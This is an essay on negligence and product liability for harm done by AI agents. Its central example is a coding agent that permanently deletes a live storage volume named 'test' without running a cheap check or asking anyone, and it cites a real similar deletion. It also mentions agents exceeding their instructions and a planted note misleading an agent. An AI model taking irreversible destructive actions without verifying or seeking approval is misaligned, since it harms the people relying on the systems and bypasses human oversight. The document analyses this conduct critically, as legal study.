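# Who Is Accountable When an AI Agent Acts Reasonably on Incomplete Information

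## What does it mean to act reasonably on incomplete information?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, such as editing code, placing orders or deleting files. Like a person, it works from partial information, so it will sometimes cause harm through an action that was reasonable given the information it had. Who is accountable for that harm is mainly a question of civil liability law, the rules on when one party must compensate another. Those rules were developed for people and companies, and lawyers disagree about how well they fit software that makes choices. In most cases, accountability depends a good deal on who had the missing information or could most easily have obtained it.

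Suppose a firm sells online booking to hair salons and uses a coding agent for maintenance. An engineer asks the agent to free up storage space. The agent finds a volume (a rented block of disk space in a data centre) whose name begins with "test". The firm's written conventions describe such volumes as disposable, and the few records the agent opens belong to customers with names like Jane Sample, so it deletes the volume. But two months earlier, during an outage, another engineer had hurriedly pointed the live booking service at that volume and never renamed it, so nine hundred salons lose their appointments. A single command would have listed the services connected to the volume, and messaging the engineer would have taken a few minutes. In a similar real case, an agent deleted a database at the company PocketOS.

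The developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent. The deployer is the booking firm, which put the agent into use and set its permissions. The user is the engineer who typed the request.

### The decision to delete and the decision to stop looking

The deletion is hard to fault given the name, the conventions and the sample records. Plenty of experienced human engineers would have done the same on that evidence, and the bad outcome does not make it a bad decision. But the earlier decision to stop investigating, perhaps one that nobody consciously made, looks careless because deletion was permanent and the check would have taken seconds. How much checking is enough depends on the effort a check takes and the loss it might prevent.

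Moral philosophers have argued over cases with this structure for decades. Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, separated the "benighting act", in which a person culpably fails to find something out, from the "unwitting wrongful act" that the person later commits in ignorance. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, gives the example of Anne, a lifeguard who slips out of her training for a cigarette, knowing that she may miss something important. She misses the lesson on infant CPR. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR, and the infant dies when infant CPR would have saved the child.

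Philosophers disagree about whether Anne is to blame for the death or only for the cigarette break. Conservatives in this debate think that culpable ignorance excuses nothing, moderates think it partly excuses the later act, and liberals think it excuses that act completely. Liberals argue that blame requires a bad motive behind the act, and at the poolside Anne was trying to save a life. Goodrich, a moderate, replies that the wrongness of an act can be enough to ground blame, that good motives are only a possible excuse, and that we can look beyond the moment of the act to judge how good an excuse is. Smith once thought the stricter positions could be defended by appeal to moral luck, the idea that blame may depend on how things happen to turn out, but she now thinks no argument supports them.

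Courts awarding damages for carelessness can mostly avoid this dispute. They do not need proof of a bad motive, and they can treat the failure to find out as the careless act and the later damage as its result. Someone who thinks Anne was blameless at the poolside can still accept that her cigarette break led to the death and that the family has a claim.

Anne, though, made both choices herself, while in the salon case different parties made them. The agent deleted the volume, but the developer's training shaped how readily it investigates before a destructive step, and the booking firm let it delete volumes without asking anyone. A company may have made the careless decision months earlier, before the volume existed.

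### Four kinds of missing information

To find that decision, one has to know why the information was missing.

Sometimes nobody could have obtained the missing information. Suppose the volume held only test data, but deleting it wiped a neighbouring volume because of an undiscovered fault in the data centre's software. No check by the agent and no reasonable test by the developer would have revealed the danger. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes a comparable situation: a developer tests a system fully but misses a bias in the training data, and people who follow the system's output cause harm although everyone seems to have acted reasonably. The victim then bears the loss unless the law imposes liability without fault. The Law Commission does not treat this outcome as automatically wrong, since the law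 already leaves many harms caused by people uncompensated.

In the original story, the agent could have found the missing information by listing the connected services, but it did not. This suggests that accountability lies with whoever determined how the agent checks. That is the developer if the agent habitually skips such queries, and the deployer if it let the agent delete without a confirmation gate, a point at which the agent must get approval before it acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions place such harm within what a deployer "knows or ought to know", which would weaken any plea by the booking firm that it never expected the harm. Lawyers call the "ought to know" part constructive knowledge, meaning that a court treats people as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed.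 Every published incident strengthens the argument, which applies to developers at least as much as to deployers.

A developer or deployer may also have had the missing information and failed to pass it on. The engineer who rerouted the booking service knew that the volume was live, yet nobody at the firm corrected the conventions that the agent read. The developer might also have found in its own tests that the agent relied too heavily on names, and not warned its customers. The Law Commission suggests that developers or distributors perhaps have, or should have, a duty to tell users about a system's limitations. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science and law both recognise the problem of under-specification, where the person giving a task does not spell out everything that matters. For example, someone who tells an agent to "free up some space" also means that it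 should not delete anything in use. In each case, the party that had the missing information is the natural one to answer for its absence.

Finally, a third party may have hidden or misstated the truth. A contractor might have copied real customer records into the test account and reported them as synthetic, or an intruder might have planted a note in the project files marking the volume as safe to delete. In either case, the agent could check and still get the wrong answer. The deceiver is the obvious person to pursue, if anyone can find them and they have money, but others may share the liability. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable means of attack, so a company that left its agent open to planted instructions cannot count on blaming the intruder alone.

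Real cases will mix these categories. In the salon case, the agent could have run a command, and the firm could have renamed a volume, which would have taken even less effort. A case's category can also change over time, because a fault that nobody could have known about on Monday may be public knowledge by Friday. And some harms that seem to come from missing information have a different cause. The Law Commission imagines a well-tested cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish. Perhaps it misidentified the infant as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess. Only the misidentification would be a gap in information. In the other case, the robot would have identified the infant correctly but pursued its goal in a way that no one wanted.

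### The legal terms and the possible defendants

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The most important tort here is negligence, which Choi boils down to "undue carelessness". A claimant usually has to prove four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant some care. Modern courts tend to read this broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others.
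- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning the caution that a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have shown.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it.
- **Injury.** The claimant suffered actual harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence, and neither is a firm whose agent deletes unexamined volumes and gets lucky.

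Missing information matters most when deciding breach. The standard is objective, so a developer is not excused because it had never heard of a common safety technique, or because it followed industry practice when the whole industry is lax. But Choi does not think a reasonable developer must adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet used in practice. Injury can also be an obstacle for the salons, because American courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, without bodily injury or property damage, and leave such disputes to contract law. Lost bookings may well count as purely financial loss.

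Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. It applies to some defective products, and the defect may be in one unit or in the design of the whole line. Choi adds that American courts have brought so much reasonableness back into product cases that many now resemble negligence claims. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. An employer, for instance, is liable for employees' careless acts in the course of their work.

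Besides the developer, deployer and user, the Law Commission counts as possible defendants the company that prepared the training data, the one that built a product around the model and the one that sold it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, in part because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The victim therefore has incomplete information too, which may determine whether a claim succeeds.

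Victims also differ in what they could have done to protect themselves. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who has no idea that AI is involved in the treatment, and concludes that existing tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, reached a similar view of English law in a July 2026 legal statement on harm from AI (Fountain Court, 2026). According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks that careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm and that developers of narrow, task-specific tools may often owe a duty of care. It considers makers of general-purpose models less likely to be liable when the harm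 comes from a use that they could not foresee or that someone downstream tested badly. Liability therefore roughly follows who has the information, since the maker of a narrow tool has a much better idea of what the tool will encounter. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

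### Why nobody can sue the agent

A defendant needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. People and companies have it, but AI agents do not in England or the United States. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee as other states with such laws. AI systems already had no rights or duties, so these laws change little for now and mainly stop judges from creating any.

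The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that, in practice, an AI agent cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. The Taskforce reasons that an employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system can commit no wrong of its own, although a firm may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

The word "agent" is misleading here because an agent in the legal sense is a person authorised to act for another, and software is not a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless expects courts to treat an AI agent as the deployer's instrument, because the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on the deployer's behalf. Since the AI agent cannot owe a duty, someone else must. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not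 plead that it "autonomously caused the harm", but may still contest causation and foreseeability.

There may still be what the Law Commission calls "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is liable. AI Frontiers reports a proposal by the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. An agent with its own goals and resources might respond to the threat of losing them. The AI Frontiers commentary argues for keeping this option open, but accepts that personhood could weaken human accountability and is probably unwarranted for today's language models. Personhood would also do little for the salons, because they would gain nothing by suing an agent with no money, and the booking firm would still have been the one that left a test name on a live volume.

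### Accountability beyond damages

In the wider sense, an accountable party not only pays compensation but also explains what happened, puts it right and faces some sanction if it was at fault. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written. Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, compare such systems to dogs with owners, meaning that the agency or company behind the chatbot has to fix its mistakes as well as compensate anyone it harmed.

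When an English public authority has to give reasons for a decision, they must be good enough for the person affected to see whether to challenge it. The Law Commission doubts that this is always possible when an opaque AI system made the decision. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when systems can change things and not just read them, liability has to be reflected in preventive controls and in evidence that people can review later, or it will take effect only after the damage. For the deleted volume, that evidence would be a log showing what the agent read, which permission it used and which queries it never ran. Without the log, the salons may never learn whether the agent failed to check or the firm failed to tell it.

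Sanctions can fall on the wrong person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people take the blame for AI decisions they had little practical control over. At the booking firm, the engineer who typed the request is the most likely to be blamed, despite having set none of the agent's permissions and never having heard about the rerouting.

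## When does negligence law require finding out more before acting?

Negligence law judges a decision by what the decision-maker knew, or should have known, at the time. To win, the salons must therefore show not only that the volume was live, but that reasonable care by the developer or the booking firm would have revealed this before the deletion.

### What the law treats people as knowing

American judges often turn to the Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 3 of the third Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of preventing it. What the parties learned afterwards should therefore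 not affect whether the conduct was negligent.

Section 12 of the second Restatement distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." A person has "reason to know" a fact if information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. *Unfair Standard?*, from the insurance-claims magazine CLM, points out that this phrase does not let a jury consider facts the person could have discovered. Only "should know" carries a duty to inquire, because it includes constructive knowledge and so lets the jury consider those facts.

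The booking firm probably had reason to know that the volume was live, since its own engineer had moved the service there and courts usually treat a company as knowing what its staff learn at work. The developer had no such information, so a claim against it would have to rest on what it should have known about how the agent tends to behave.

An ordinary person cannot investigate everything, so something has to prompt an inquiry. In the Wisconsin case *Zdunek v. Thomas*, the court described a general rule that if circumstances fairly put a person on inquiry and the means of knowledge are at hand, a person who does not inquire is answerable for whatever a proper inquiry would have shown. In the salon case, the agent had the means, because one command would have listed the connected services. It is less clear whether anything put the agent on inquiry. The name and the sample records were reassuring,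 but the permanence of the deletion was perhaps reason enough to look. If the agent had seen that something had written to the volume thirty seconds earlier, it would almost certainly have been on inquiry.

People who perceive less than others must make up for it. In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), a nearly blind salesman in Philadelphia walked onto a pile of loose earth and fell into a trench in the pavement. He lost his claim because he had used no cane, guide dog or companion. A later blind claimant in the same city, in *Davis v. Feinstein*, had been tapping the ground with a cane when he fell into an open cellar, and he kept his jury award. The court required him to make a reasonable effort, not to discover everything a sighted person would have seen. Both cases concern a claimant's care for his own safety, but the same reasoning applies to a company that deploys an agent able to see only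 the files it opens. The company would need to give the agent a way to find out what those files leave out, but it would not be negligent merely because a reasonable search missed something.

Sometimes reasonable care means passing information on. *Bullock v. Tamiami Trail Tours* (1959), also in Open Casebook, concerned a Black couple from Jamaica who sat together near the front of a bus in segregated Florida in 1956. The wife looked white to other passengers. A man boarded, beat the husband and slapped the wife. The company had sent its drivers a bulletin about possible racial disturbances, but nobody had warned the couple, who did not know the local customs. The appeals court held the company liable because it should have foreseen the danger in time to warn them. Bus companies owe passengers an especially high standard of care, so a software company might not have to disclose as much. But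 a developer who knows that its agent relies on names too readily is in a similar position to the bus company when its customer does not know this.

The duty to inquire also has limits. A driver with the right of way may normally assume that cross traffic will stop at a stop sign. The New Hampshire landlord case in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability* starts from the rule that private persons have no general duty to protect others from crime. Guarding constantly against every possible wrongdoer would usually be a greater burden than the risk justifies. An agent's deployer can likewise rely on a good deal of information without verifying it, depending on how burdensome verification would be.

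### The Hand formula and the price of a check

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. Two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines badly, six barges broke adrift, and a tanker's propeller punched a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to tell their crews that it was leaking, and it sank.

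Judge Learned Hand set out the test in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York. Call the probability of an accident P, the loss if it happens L, and the burden of adequate precautions B. An owner who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures, and his ruling was narrow. He held that the barge's owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges. This bargee had invented his excuse, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The owner still recovered the collision damage in full, because the men handling the lines would have ignored the bargee's protests. A party is held responsible for missing information only if having it would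 have changed what happened.

The formula needs a small extension to cover checks, since a check prevents harm only when there is an error to find and the check finds it. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, L the loss if it is, c the cost of checking and q the fraction of mistakes that the check catches. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L, because the firm pays for the check every time and still suffers the mistakes that slip through. The check is worth making when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

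c < p × q × L.

The right-hand side is the value of the information, meaning the expected loss that checking avoids.

Suppose deleting a live volume would cost everyone involved $500,000 in total, there is a 2% chance the volume is live despite its name, and asking a colleague takes $25 of working time and catches 95% of mistakes. Asking then saves an expected 0.02 × 0.95 × $500,000, or $9,500. That is 380 times what it costs, so not asking looks plainly careless.

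The question stops being worth asking when the chance of error falls below about 1 in 19,000. At that rate, the firm would spend $475,000 on 19,000 questions to avoid an expected loss of the same amount. An automatic lookup that costs $1 and catches the same share of mistakes stays worthwhile down to about 1 in 475,000. It is hard to imagine an agent reliable enough to skip that lookup before a permanent deletion.

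A firm need not make every check that would be worthwhile on its own. If the lookup finds nothing, the chance of error falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Asking a colleague would still save about $480 on average, provided the colleague catches mistakes that the lookup misses. But if the chance of error had been only 0.1% before the lookup, asking after a clean result would save just under $24, and the firm could reasonably proceed without asking. Asking is also worth less if the colleague would read the same misleading name and approve.

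Real courts rarely have numbers like these, and each company knows different ones. The developer can measure across many customers how often its agent misjudges a volume, but it does not know what any particular customer stores. The booking firm knows what an outage costs but knows little about the agent's error rate unless the developer tells it. The firm also cannot leave the salons' losses out of L just because others bear them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the total of precaution costs and expected harm, whoever bears them.

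Shavell adds that negligence law cannot enforce precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. Courts can observe an agent's checks more easily if the deployer logs its queries. They may have much more difficulty observing how hard the developer looked for dangerous habits during training.

### The tugs without radios

Hand had already dealt with a defendant who lacked the means to find out more. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last good shelter for some distance, in fair weather at about midnight on the eighth. A gale rose off the New Jersey coast the next day, and each tug lost its last barge.

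The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. The morning forecast mentioned increasing winds, and the master of another tow, who also saw his barometer falling slightly, put in at the breakwater that afternoon. Three more tows followed him. The evening forecast had worsened to "fresh to strong" winds, and it came in time for the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* to take shelter. Neither tug heard it. The only radio receivers aboard were the masters' own, which were "partly a toy" and did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received such a report.

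In *The Tj Hooper* (1932), Hand held for the Second Circuit that industry practice did not excuse the tugs' owner, even though only one line supplied its tugs with receivers. Common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what care is required. A reliable receiver was cheap and gave a tug twice-daily forecasts it could not get any other way. The court held the tugs liable together with the barges, whose pumps had failed in weather they should have withstood.

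The masters' decision to sail on in fair weather was sensible given the information they had. The owner's earlier choice to leave the crews without the forecast counted against the tugs. The booking firm made much the same choice if it deployed an agent with permission to delete volumes but no way to check what was connected to them. Showing that rival agents also lacked this check would not help the firm or the developer much, especially if one or two competitors had already added it.

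Hand's view of common practice still holds, at least roughly. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions about technologies ranging from railways to digital platforms. They found that complying with a technical standard almost never settled a case for the defendant, and that breaking one was rarely enough by itself to lose. Courts asked whether the standard fitted the risk and reflected knowledge at the time. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to be even weaker safe harbours, because standards bodies are writing them with little accident experience to learn from. A developer could follow such a standard faithfully and still lack a check that a jury thinks obvious.

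Doctors and lawyers are held to a more lenient standard, known as customary care. They answer for departing from an established practice in their profession, and following a minority school of thought can be a defence. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI developers better while their methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about what is safe. It would leave developers room to try different ways of making an agent cautious. But it would also have cleared the tug owner if he had shown that sailing without a radio was an accepted custom, which is a serious drawback when a whole industry saves money by not seeking information. Choi accepts that some practices would still be obviously unacceptable under the customary standard.

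The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, adopted in 1972, forbid crews to make assumptions from "scanty information", especially scanty radar information. Crews must use every available means that suits the conditions to work out whether they risk a collision, and if in doubt must assume they do. If they need more time to assess the situation, they must slow down or stop. An agent following the same rule would treat a volume as live until it had evidence otherwise, and would leave the volume alone while it waited for an answer. The rule suits ships because a needless change of course usually does little harm compared with a collision. A needless delay before a deletion normally does little harm too, but a firm that applied the rule to every trivial action would get very little work out of its agent.

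### When there is no time to find out

Hand was more forgiving about what the tug masters did once the storm broke. Turning back would have meant towing the barges into heavy seas, and going on was also dangerous. He treated the masters' decision as final unless they had made a plain error, and he found none.

The sudden-emergency doctrine applies similar reasoning on land. When someone must respond quickly to an unexpected danger, the court does not expect the judgment of someone with time to reflect calmly. In the New York case *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked hard and leapt out, and the empty cab ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court found that he was not negligent. Courts in several American states no longer give juries a separate instruction on emergencies,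 because the standard of reasonable care "under all the circumstances" already takes emergencies into account.

An emergency raises c in the formula, because the delay needed for a check may itself cause the harm. Suppose the booking service's main disk will be full in ninety seconds, taking all nine hundred salons offline. Waiting for a colleague to reply could easily do more harm than deleting the wrong volume. But an automatic lookup takes about a second, so software may have plenty of time to check even when a human would have none. The emergency doctrine also does not help a defendant whose own carelessness created the emergency. If the firm had ignored warnings about the disk for three weeks, the lack of time would not excuse it.

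### Judging the missed check in hindsight

When a court asks whether someone should have checked, it already knows what the check would have found. This leads to hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates and a half-hour recording of a dispute about a drawbridge. The precaution was again a person on watch. For $100,000 a year, the city of Duluth could employ a bridge operator through the winter to monitor the river and raise the bridge if it threatened to cause a flood. A flood would cost $1,000,000. The instructions applied Hand's formula, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

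One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge and flooded a bakery. Only 24% of the planning group (6 of 25) thought the city should hire the operator, but 57% of the trial groups (29 of 51) found the city liable for not hiring one.

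The judge also warned some of the trial participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. The warning made no measurable difference: 56% found the city liable with it and 58% without it.

The experiment's participants were students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and nobody told them that a claimant bears the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the gap. Participants who reached the same verdict gave nearly the same probability estimates whichever group they were in, so some may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it. Kamin and Rachlinski also say the planning group may have been the one in error, because people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the trial groups' estimates may have been more accurate. Even then, defendants who took the precautions that seemed sensible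 at the time would face a harsher test in court.

Professional training does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case, either with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered the harm that occurred more foreseeable and found negligence more often, but knowing it made no significant difference to whether they thought some general kind of harm was foreseeable. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* also found that a harmful outcome raised people's estimates of how probable the harm had been, which led them to attribute more negligence.

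Not every study finds that hindsight affects the verdict. *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases* reports an experiment on liability for other people's wrongs in which hindsight raised probability estimates, as usual, but did not change judgments of negligence. The evidence that hindsight distorts probability estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes verdicts.

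The most thorough remedy researchers have proposed for hindsight bias is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the precautions were reasonable before they hear what happened. Jurors would probably still guess from the lawsuit that something had gone wrong. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think split trials are impossible in Germany, partly because a negligence offence there requires proof of the harm. A less drastic option is a verdict form that makes jurors write down other ways events might have gone. Coming up with alternatives has reduced the bias in laboratory studies, but just asking people to imagine them did not reduce it in the drawbridge experiment.

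Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, is more optimistic about instructions. According to JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight*, Conklin found that a prompt significantly reduced the bias when jurors heard it before the evidence. Timing may not fully explain the different results, because the judge in the drawbridge experiment also gave a warning at the start.

*How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that auditors tend to take excessive care when they expect judges to show hindsight bias. In the model, capping damages or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence generally does not solve this problem efficiently. Developers who expected the same treatment might make their agents ask for confirmation even when it isn't worth the interruption.

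Oeberst and Goeckenjan also suggest blind expert reports, in which an expert assesses the decision using only the information the defendant had. This could work unusually well for AI agents, because a complete log would show exactly which files the agent had read, whereas hindsight can distort a human engineer's memory of what was on the screen. The deployer could give that log to several experienced engineers, without revealing the outcome, and ask whether they would have deleted the volume or looked further.

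Hindsight matters much less when the missing check was very cheap. A juror who put the chance of error in the salon case at 20%, when it was really 2%, would still correctly conclude that someone should have spent $25 on a question. Hindsight is more dangerous when the check is expensive. A $5,000 manual audit before each deletion is worth its price only if the chance of error is above about 1%. If the true chance was 0.5% and hindsight made it look like 2%, a court would wrongly find the firm negligent for skipping the audit.

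## Is a product defective if it made a sensible choice that turned out badly?

In negligence, the salons would have to prove that the developer or the booking firm was careless. They could also bring a product liability claim against the developer, for which they would have to prove that the agent was defective when the developer supplied it and that the defect caused their loss. The court would look mainly at the agent itself, and less at how carefully anyone had built it.

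American courts adopted strict liability partly because complicated production made it hard for injured people to investigate a product and prove negligence, as Chagal-Feferkorn recounts in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019). Manufacturers know their products' designs and the possible alternatives, but they know less about how customers will use them.

The booking firm uses the agent and does not sell it, so the salons would normally still need a negligence or contract claim against the firm.

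### Manufacturing, warning and design defects

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as glass particles in one bottle of a soft drink. In most American states, the seller is liable for it even if the factory was careful. Manufacturing defects will rarely matter for AI agents, because every customer gets the same software and a flaw in its behavior will appear in every copy. A corrupted installation might count as a manufacturing defect.

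A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a hidden danger that the manufacturer knew or should have known about. A developer could be liable on this ground if it knew its agent relied on names too readily and did not tell the booking firm. The claim would not depend on whether the agent's choice was sensible given the evidence it had.

Most claims about an agent's decisions will concern design defects, for which American courts have two tests. Under the older consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most states have moved to the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a feasible alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at a cost no greater than the value of the added safety.

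### Applying the tests to an agent that chose well on poor data

An ordinary buyer might well expect a coding agent to check whether a volume is in use before permanently deleting it. If so, the agent fails the consumer expectations test even if its inference from the name was reasonable. But buyers may have no settled expectations about how an agent investigates, and the test works poorly for bystanders, who presumably had no expectations of the product at all. The salons are bystanders and may not have known that the booking firm used an agent.

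The risk-utility test suits the problem better. Chagal-Feferkorn gives the example of a medical algorithm that decides whether to treat a disease. Left untreated, the disease clears up in 99% of patients and kills the other 1%. She scores a death as 100 units of harm and the side effects of unnecessary treatment as 10. For every hundred patients, treating no one causes 100 units of harm and treating everyone causes at least 990. The algorithm should therefore recommend no treatment, and it is not defective even though one patient in a hundred will die.

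She adds in a footnote that the answer would probably change if the algorithm had ignored critical information that was available. To see why using her numbers, suppose a blood test identifies the patients who need treatment, treatment saves them, and the test costs the equivalent of 0.5 units per patient. Testing a hundred people uses 50 units and treating the one who needs it adds about 10 in side effects, so the total is 60 instead of 100. Without the test, not treating was still the best recommendation available. The claimant's alternative design would be the same algorithm preceded by a blood test, which would be worth adopting if the test cost less than 0.9 units per patient.

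The same reasoning applies to a missing sensor. A robot mower with only a bump sensor might register a sleeping dog as long grass and drive on. Driving on would be right given that reading, but the dog's owner could argue that a reasonable design would have included a cheap heat sensor. The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* had a similar fault: they lacked radios.

Courts judge the design of a whole product line, so the calculation covers deletions by all the developer's customers, not just one deletion. Suppose that one deletion in 2,000 removes something still in use, and each such mistake costs $20,000 on average. A $1 lookup before each deletion that catches 95% of these mistakes would save about $9.50 per deletion, so an agent without it looks defective. Having a person approve every deletion would cost $25 per deletion and save at most $10, so the developer need not make approval the default.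 The booking firm might still be negligent for not requiring approval, because it knew that a mistake on its own systems could cost far more than $20,000.

The claimant also has to show that the alternative would have worked. This is fairly easy if the alternative is adding a lookup to an existing agent, because an expert can run the agent with and without it. It is much harder to show that the developer should have trained the model differently, since a retrained model might investigate more before deletions but make new mistakes elsewhere. Claimants will therefore probably prefer to base their claims on missing checks, sensors and gates rather than on the model's judgment.

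More checking does not always make a design better either. Chagal-Feferkorn describes a future "robo-doctor" that considers every rare condition before each diagnosis. It might take so long that hospitals would not buy it and patients would refuse to give their full histories. A Texas court made a similar point about cars in *Turner v. General Motors* (1974), saying that a manufacturer does not have to make a change that adds little safety, spoils the vehicle and costs a great deal.

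### Why a sensible action may not be a malfunction

Sometimes a claimant can win without identifying the defect. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a court may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. The facts of *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) are the classic example. The steering wheel of a ten-day-old car spun in the driver's hands, and the car hit a wall. The crash damaged the front end too badly for anyone to find the fault, but the steering of a new car does not ordinarily fail that way unless the car is defective.

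Software can malfunction in this sense. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died. One bug occurred when an operator changed the prescribed treatment during the eight seconds in which the machine was setting its magnets. The machine did not detect the change, so it delivered a dose that nobody had prescribed. The lawsuits settled before trial, but a jury could easily have inferred a defect.

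A sensible decision that goes wrong does not support the same inference. Careful human engineers also delete live volumes with misleading names, so the deletion alone is weak evidence that something was wrong with the agent. The agent read the files, drew a plausible conclusion and ran the command correctly. If it had listed the connected services, seen the live booking service and deleted the volume anyway, the doctrine would fit much better.

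A good deal depends on how one describes the product's function. If the agent's job was to free up space, it did its job. If its job was to free up space without deleting anything in use, it failed, and the salons could call that a malfunction. Courts would probably look at what the developer had promised, and the broader description may sometimes succeed. But if every bad outcome counted as a malfunction, developers would be liable for all the harm their agents cause, and the requirement of a defect would mean very little. (There is also a proposal to move the malfunction doctrine into negligence law.)

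The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld addressed the same difficulty for cars in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). If the hardware fails or a programming error makes the system malfunction, the manufacturer is strictly liable. But a fully functioning autonomous vehicle will also crash occasionally, because no way of driving removes all risk. Geistfeld thinks liability for those crashes should depend on whether the manufacturer designed the driving system to be reasonably safe and adequately warned people about the remaining risk.

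He argues that courts can judge this from the performance of the whole fleet, because the same system drives every car. A manufacturer could show by testing before sale that its vehicles are sufficiently safer than human-driven ones, and could tell buyers about the remaining risk through the cost of insuring the vehicle. Courts would then not have to examine each manoeuvre, and manufacturers would have a target they could plan for. However, a good average can hide the lack of a cheap safeguard. A coding agent might lose less data than human engineers do and still lack the $1 lookup, and I see nothing in the risk-utility test that would excuse this because of the agent's good record.

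### Whether American courts treat software as a product

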